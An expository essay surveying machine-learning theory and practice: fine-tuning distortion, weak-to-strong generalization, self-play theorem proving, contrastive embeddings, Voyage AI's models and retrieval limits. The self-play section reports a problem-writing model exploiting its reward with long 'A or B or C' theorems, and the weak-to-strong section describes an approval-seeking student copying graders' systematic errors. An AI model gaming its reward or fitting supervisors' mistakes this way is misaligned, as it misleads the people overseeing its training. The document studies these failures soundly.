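Suppose a network computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a head v. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. But x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data. A linear probe learns v = 1, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0, with very small steps, increases v and b₁ together until their product is 1, and stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. The network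 fits the training data perfectly, but when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. If fine-tuning started from v = 2, it would output 1.82.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound on the target error of fine-tuning that holds throughout training in two-layer linear networks. The bound grows with the initial error of the head, and it is informative only when the pretrained features are good and the target domain contains directions missing from the training data. Stopping early does not help, because the target error is never low during training.

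The remedy is to train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole model starting from that probe. In the example, the probe's loss is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the feature. Kumar and colleagues proved that the two-stage method works when the features are perfect, but had no proof for imperfect features. They therefore tested it on real image classifiers, averaging results over six source-domain tests and ten target-domain tests.

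| Method | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning in eight of the ten target domains. The two exceptions were datasets that closely copy the source domain, as the theory predicts. Direct measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of target images by 0.0167. This contrast is much smaller than in the linear example, where one feature direction does not move at all. Starting fine-tuning from a linear probe did reduce both movements, to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

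These results concern the image models of 2022. When developers fine-tune a language model to write text, they normally keep its pretrained output layer, so training does not start with the random head that causes the distortion in the theorem. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how much fine-tuning damages a current language model.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

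Self-training is closely related to weak-to-strong generalization, a topic in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them, developers will have to train them on labels that are sometimes wrong. The hope is that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will do better than the supervisor. In experiments where a small language model supervises a larger one, the larger one often does.

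Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the expansion argument to this case. Their supervisor can leave examples unlabelled, and their student need only give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, a more realistic demand than resisting every permitted edit. If the supervisor mislabels a share α of the labelled examples in a class, then

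student's error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · ν,

where ν is the share of examples on which the student is not stable in this sense. The factor c now measures how well correctly labelled examples connect to mislabelled ones: any large enough set of the former, with share p, must have neighbours among at least a share c·p of the latter. The bound also requires that the student fit the supervisor's labels reasonably well. A fully stable student that disagrees with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is wrong is sure to do better if c exceeds two thirds.

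In their experiment, the supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if less often. Reviews with equal counts got no label. The student was a linear probe on a pretrained language model's embeddings.

| True class | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
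| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the supervisor on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds had indicated. It also did much better than chance on reviews the rule had left unlabelled, with errors of 16 and 29 percent. The measured values of c are estimates from a heuristic search, because checking every subset is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues proved that a finite sample is enough in principle, since only the sets the student could produce need to expand.

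However, their check requires the true labels to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers. A developer who had reliable labels for a superhuman model's hardest tasks would not need a weak supervisor for those tasks. The developer could measure c on easier tasks, but applying the result to harder ones assumes that the mistakes have the same structure, which is an assumption about distribution shift.

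Systematic mistakes are the most serious gap. Suppose human graders consistently approve of a certain kind of persuasive but false answer. Such answers may have few neighbours that the graders label correctly, so nothing corrects the student. A student that seeks approval would fit the graders' labels perfectly, including the errors. The theorem guarantees correction only when the student cannot copy the supervisor's mistakes without making others, and a more capable student may be better at copying them. Even a student that only counts words would reproduce the film-review rule exactly, by learning the two words the rule uses.

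### Self-play with a proof checker

In formal mathematics, a developer can avoid wrong labels because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A model can attempt a theorem many times and train only on the proofs that pass. But if it never proves the hard theorems, it gets no training data from them, and progress stalls.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) addresses this shortage with self-play, in which the same model both invents new theorems and tries to prove them. The invented theorems are meant to be just beyond what the model can currently prove, so their difficulty rises as it improves. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a related project, notes that with this approach the invented theorems tend to cluster around a few topics and training can become unstable.

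In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (April 2026), Ma's student Luke Bailey, with Wen and colleagues, examined much longer runs. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs and trained it on a fixed set of 3,323 problems. In each round, a solver made eight attempts at every problem. For each problem still unsolved, a problem-writer produced an easier, related one. The writer's reward was zero if the solver always failed or if the new problem was among the easiest 30 percent. Otherwise it was 1 − s, where s was the share of attempts that succeeded.

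The writer learned to exploit this reward. Late in training, more than 80 percent of its problems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original problems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. These problems were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little that helped with the original set. The proof checker couldn't prevent this because it doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving.

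Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The writer's reward became the product of the two scores. With the Guide, the writer's problems stayed close to the originals in length and form, and the solver had solved more of the original problems at every point in training. The eventual share of solved problems, estimated from a fitted curve, is 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. This 1.6-point difference is modest, since the researchers treat gaps below 1.1 points with caution. Both versions clearly outperformed training without invented problems.

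The Guide also offers no assurance against exploits the researchers did not anticipate. They wrote its instructions to penalize flaws they had found by reading the invented problems during a long trial run, and the Guide then stayed fixed during training.

After 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model made only four attempts at each problem, but the smaller one had trained on these problems for about 200 rounds. The result shows how much extra computation can improve a small model's performance on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics in general.

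*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses self-play using a condition similar to expansion. It links theorems of similar difficulty for the prover and shows that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the rounds of self-play if every finite set of theorems has enough links leading out of it. This growth could come from increasingly complicated arithmetic exercises, so the paper also proposes a measure of diversity that favours theorems that open up new areas.

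## Contrastive learning, embeddings and Voyage AI

A linear probe can use only the distinctions that the embedding preserves. Contrastive learning trains an embedding without labels, by placing two versions of the same item close together and unrelated items apart. For photographs, the two versions are usually augmentations of the same picture, such as random crops, colour changes or blurring. A linear probe on the resulting embedding often separates cows from camels well, even though the embedding was trained without those labels.

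### The spectral contrastive loss

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, explained this success with a loss that resembles the ones in common use but is easier to analyse:

L(f) = −2 · E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, a list of k numbers, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The images x and x⁺ are two augmentations of one photograph, x⁻ is an augmentation of another photograph drawn at random, and E denotes an average. The first term lowers the loss when the embeddings of x and x⁺ match. The second pushes the embeddings of unrelated images towards being perpendicular. Without the second term, the network could lower the loss without limit by giving every image the same embedding and making it ever larger.

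The analysis is based on a graph whose nodes are all possible augmented images. The weight of the link between two nodes, w(x, x′), is the probability that augmenting a randomly chosen photograph produces that pair. Two images of quite different-looking bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldog images can connect them. Photographs of a husky and a cat share almost no augmentations, so links between huskies and cats are very rare. Like the expansion assumption, the graph describes the whole population of images rather than a collected dataset.

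Let w(x) be the total weight of the links at node x, which is also the probability of drawing x. Now take a table with the entry w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) for each pair of nodes, and try to approximate it by giving each node a list u(x) of k numbers, so that u(x)·u(x′) comes close to the entry. If u(x) = √w(x) · f(x), the total squared error expands to

constant − 2 · Σ w(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + Σ w(x)w(x′) (f(x)·f(x′))².

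The first sum is an average over pairs of augmentations of one photograph, and the second is an average over independent pairs. Apart from the constant, this is the contrastive loss. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the best approximation of the table. By a classical theorem of linear algebra, that approximation uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

An eigenvector assigns a number to every node so that multiplying by the table only rescales the numbers, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. When the eigenvalue is large, strongly linked nodes get similar numbers, so the leading eigenvectors identify groups with many links inside and few links leaving. The table would be far too large to build, so the network trains on sampled pairs and learns a function that computes each node's numbers from the image. The loss determines these numbers only up to a rotation, which a linear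 probe can undo.

The guarantee for a linear probe has the form

probe error ≤ C · α/ρ²,

where C stands for a constant and factors logarithmic in k. The quantity α is the error rate of the best classifier that sees only the augmented image, so it is small if augmentation rarely destroys the evidence for the label. The quantity ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into k/2 parts (rounded down). For each way of cutting it, find the part that loses the largest share of its link weight to other parts; ρ is the smallest such share that any cut achieves. The theorem requires k to be at least twice the number of classes, and it assumes that the network can represent a minimizer of the loss and that training finds one. A further theorem adds error terms for finite amounts of data.

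The proof treats the labels as a list of zeros and ones, one for each node. Few links cross between classes, so linked nodes usually have the same entry. Any component of the list outside the leading eigenvectors would often differ between linked nodes, so that component must be small. The list is therefore nearly a weighted sum of the leading eigenvectors, which a linear probe can compute.

This theorem assumes less about each class than the self-training theorem does. "Dog" may split into breeds with no links between them, provided that k is more than twice the number of separate groups. However, nobody can calculate a percentage from the bound for a real dataset, because C is unspecified and ρ depends on every possible way of cutting an enormous graph. In practice, the loss works about as well as other methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a linear probe reached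 66.97 percent accuracy after 100 passes through the data, while four established methods scored between 66.5 and 68.1 percent.

### Transfer between domains

The same graph can show when a classifier trained in one domain will work in another. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studies a network pretrained with contrastive learning on unlabelled images from both domains, then trained on labels from the source domain only. Its simplest example has four nodes, for sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies, and only the sketches have labels.

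Suppose each node has a link of weight 0.6 to itself, 0.15 to the node that shares only its domain, 0.2 to the node that shares only its class, and 0.05 to the node that shares neither. Each row below describes one of the graph's four eigenvectors. The last column gives the eigenvalues after swapping the weights 0.2 and 0.05.

| Direction | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | After the swap |
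|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 1 | 1 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class times domain | + | − | − | + | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For example, for the class direction, the clock sketch's links contribute 0.6 − 0.15 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.6. With room for three features, the network keeps the first three directions and drops the last. Among sketches, only the class direction distinguishes clocks from butterflies, so the probe relies on it. That direction has the same sign for clock photos as for clock sketches, and the probe labels every photo correctly.

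After the swap, class has the smallest eigenvalue and drops out. The probe still has 100 percent accuracy on sketches because it can use class times domain instead. But that direction has the opposite sign in photographs, so the probe gets every photograph wrong.

The cow classifier shows how the swapped weights could arise. In that example, a cow on grass belongs to the source domain and a camel on grass to the target domain. The two images differ in both class and domain, but a tight crop of either may show only grass. If such crops link images more strongly than the animals' shapes do, the network keeps "class times domain", which here is the background.

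Shen and colleagues proved a version for any number of classes, in which examples are linked at random with the same four kinds of probability. Links between examples that differ only in class or only in domain must be more likely than links between examples that differ in both, and less likely than links between examples that share both. With one more feature than there are classes, the error on the target domain shrinks as the number of examples grows. The features can still reveal which domain an example came from, whereas many earlier domain adaptation methods tried to remove that information.

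On DomainNet, a benchmark with 40 classes of images in four styles, contrastive pretraining gave an average target accuracy of 44.9 percent. Ordinary training on source labels gave 37.7 percent with equally strong augmentations, and an established method that hides the domain gave 45.8 percent. To test the explanation, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two groups of augmented images apart, taking a high error as a sign of strong links between the groups. The error was 27.4 percent for groups that differed only in domain and 25.1 percent for groups that differed in both domain and class, so the condition held by a small margin.

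A formula based on ratios of these link strengths accounted for 78 percent of the variation in accuracy gains across 12 pairs of domains. The researchers fitted its two parameters to the same 12 pairs, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction for new pairs would be. In a more direct test on another dataset, Living-17, they pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognize, which do least to bridge the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

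### Why the graph is not enough

The graph depends on the images and the augmentations, and the 2021 theorem treats the network as a black box that can represent whatever minimizes the loss. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues objected in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) that the network's inductive biases also matter. HaoChen and Ma agreed in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022) and extended the theory to include these biases.

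One of their examples, from Saunshi and colleagues, uses inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. Augmentation leaves the first s numbers unchanged and multiplies each of the others by a random factor between 0.5 and 1. The label is the sign of one of the first s numbers. Augmentation never changes a sign, so each of the 2ᵈ sign patterns forms a separate group in the graph, and the graph alone provides no basis for preferring one way of combining them over another.

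To give all versions of an input the same embedding, a linear network must ignore every number that augmentation rescales, so s features are enough for a perfect probe. A network that can represent any function might instead encode irrelevant signs. HaoChen and Ma proved that with up to 2ᵈ⁻¹ features, some minimizers of the loss leave the probe no better than always answering zero. For d = 30 and s = 5, the linear network needs 5 features, while the unrestricted network can still fail this way with 537 million.

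They also estimated how cleanly real networks can divide the CIFAR-10 photographs into groups. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, about 5 percent of the link weight crossed between groups in the best 10-way division they found, and 46 percent in the best 300-way division. This supports the idea that the network cannot represent most of the finer groupings, although a better search might have found a cleaner division. The new theorems also require the number of features to match the number of groupings the network can represent. Practitioners do not know that number, and if they use more features, the network may omit useful ones.

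### Voyage AI and its models

The theorems above concern much simpler settings than Voyage AI's embedding models for text search, and none guarantees how well these commercial models will work. In a typical system, a developer splits documents into passages, computes an embedding for each and stores the results. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it and finds the passages with the nearest embeddings. A reranking model, which Voyage also sells, then processes the question together with each of these passages and sorts them by relevance. Reranking is more accurate than comparing embeddings but too slow to apply to millions of passages. If a language model then answers the question using the best passages, the procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation.

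The company raised $28 million before MongoDB bought it. The price was $220 million, mostly in stock, according to MarketBeat's *MongoDB Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The "purchase consideration" has also been given as $160.9 million. US accounting rules could explain the difference, though it is not clear that they do. If sellers receive shares only on condition that they stay on as employees, the rules count those shares as pay, not as part of the price. Ma remained Voyage's chief executive until March 2025, according to The Org's *Tengyu*. About a year after the purchase, MongoDB told investors that the number of customers using Voyage's embedding models had doubled, according to Constellation Research's *MongoDB*.

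In January 2026 MongoDB released four text embedding models, described in *The Voyage 4 Series Now Available* (2026): voyage-4-large, voyage-4, voyage-4-lite and voyage-4-nano. Anyone can download the weights of voyage-4-nano. Voyage-4-large is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. All four models share an embedding space, so a developer can embed documents once with voyage-4-large and embed users' questions with a cheaper model.

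Questions embedded by one model normally cannot be used to search documents embedded by a separately trained model. One model might place invoices near (1, 0) and contracts near (0, 1), and another might do the reverse. Each works well alone, since only the distances within its own space matter, but a question about invoices embedded by the second model would retrieve contracts embedded by the first. The spectral contrastive loss has the same ambiguity, because rotating every embedding leaves the loss unchanged. Models that share a space avoid this problem, so users can change the model that embeds questions without embedding every document again.

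Later releases serve narrower purposes. In June 2026, MongoDB's *voyage-context-4* introduced a model that embeds each passage with the whole document as context. This helps with a passage such as "the fee rises to 3 percent", which is hard to find if its embedding does not reflect whose fee it is. A model for searching computer code, voyage-code-4, followed in August, and OpenRouter's *voyage-code-4* lists its version date as 12 August 2026. According to the seller's description in AWS's *voyage-code-4 Embedding Model*, coding agents now make many of the searches, often exploring, backtracking and searching again within one task.

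### The case for retrieval

A company that wants a language model to answer questions about its documents has two main alternatives to retrieval, which are fine-tuning the model on the documents and putting all of them into every prompt. AI Engineer's profile of Ma describes his work as a way to avoid both memorizing a company's knowledge and reprocessing it for each question.

Retrieval lowers costs mainly when it replaces a long prompt. If the documents contain 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrieval selects 5,000 of them, the language model processes 1/2,000 as much text per question. Storing the model's intermediate results for a repeated prompt reduces the savings from retrieval, but without retrieval the documents must still fit within the model's limit on prompt length.

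Deletion and access control are stronger reasons to prefer retrieval to fine-tuning. A developer can remove a document from a search index by deleting its text and embeddings, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder and may require training again from an earlier version. A search system can also exclude salary records from searches by employees who are not allowed to see them, whereas a model fine-tuned on those records might reveal them to anyone who asks. These advantages depend on the surrounding software enforcing permissions and deleting old copies. Fine-tuning is still useful for teaching a model a skill or a style, which a retrieved passage may not convey.

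Retrieval relies on the language model using its prompt well. Ma has studied a related ability, in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept behind the examples, just as it must infer the kind of document to predict the next word. The paper proves that the model's predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if the concept is distinct enough from the alternatives and the model has perfectly learned text generated by a certain family of simple random processes. Whether real language models work this way is disputed. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that they violate a consistency condition that Bayesian learners must satisfy.

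### Retrieval and hallucination

When MongoDB (2026) announced the Voyage 4 models, it told developers that they could build applications "with reduced risk of hallucinations", meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact. This is plausible, because a language model is less likely to make something up when it is given the right passage. But the application has to find the passage and then answer truthfully, and a better embedding model directly improves only the first step.

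The effect of better retrieval on hallucination depends on what the language model does when the search system fails to find the needed passage. Suppose the system finds the passage for 80 percent of questions, and the model answers falsely 5 percent of the time when it has the passage. If the model invents an answer to half of the questions for which the passage is missing, it answers 14 percent of all questions falsely. Raising the search system's success rate to 90 percent lowers this to 9.5 percent. But if the model always declines to answer when the passage is missing, the same improvement raises false answers from 4 to 4.5 percent of all questions, because the model answers more of them. It also gives many more correct answers, so the better search system is still worth having.

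Scores on retrieval benchmarks therefore cannot establish the claim. MongoDB reports that Voyage's models consistently have the highest accuracy across categories on one such benchmark, RTEB. But RTEB measures whether a system finds relevant documents. A test of hallucination would have to compare the final answers with and without the better retrieval.

There is also independent evidence that finding the right documents can be harder than the usual benchmarks suggest. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied systems that represent each document by a single embedding. Suppose there are n documents, all embeddings have length 1, and for every possible set of k documents some question should rank exactly those k first, with scores at least 2γ above the rest. The embeddings then need at least

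log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

dimensions, meaning numbers per embedding. The reason is that questions with different answer sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit in a space of a given dimension.

With a margin of γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of 2 documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Voyage's text models offer between 256 and 2,048 dimensions, so the bound rules out retrieving every possible set of 1,000 documents at that margin, but it doesn't prevent them from finding a single passage. The bound also doesn't establish which sets a model will miss, or whether users would ask for them.

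Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT from very simple text. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things a fictional person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents are relevant to each question. The embedding models tested included Google's Gemini Embeddings and Alibaba's Qwen3, but none of Voyage's. They struggled to place even 20 percent of the relevant documents among their first 100 results, while BM25, a decades-old method based on matching words, was close to perfect.

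The models failed partly because they used their dimensions poorly. In a smaller version of the test with 46 documents, the researchers solved the task with 12 dimensions by adjusting the embeddings directly, without a language model. Real models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions still found fewer than 60 percent of the relevant documents in their first two results. Training one of them further on similar questions barely helped, though a better training method might recover some of the loss. Word matching is not a general replacement for embeddings. When the researchers substituted synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for Qwen3.

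Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it read all 46 documents together. This suggests that a strong reranker could fix many mistakes, but it can only sort the documents it receives, so if the first search returns 20 percent of the relevant ones, reranking cannot raise that share. LIMIT is deliberately extreme, and many business questions need only one passage that closely resembles the question. The risk is greater for a question such as which contracts contain a certain clause and also expire this year, because a language model that receives only some of the matching contracts might confidently give an incomplete list.
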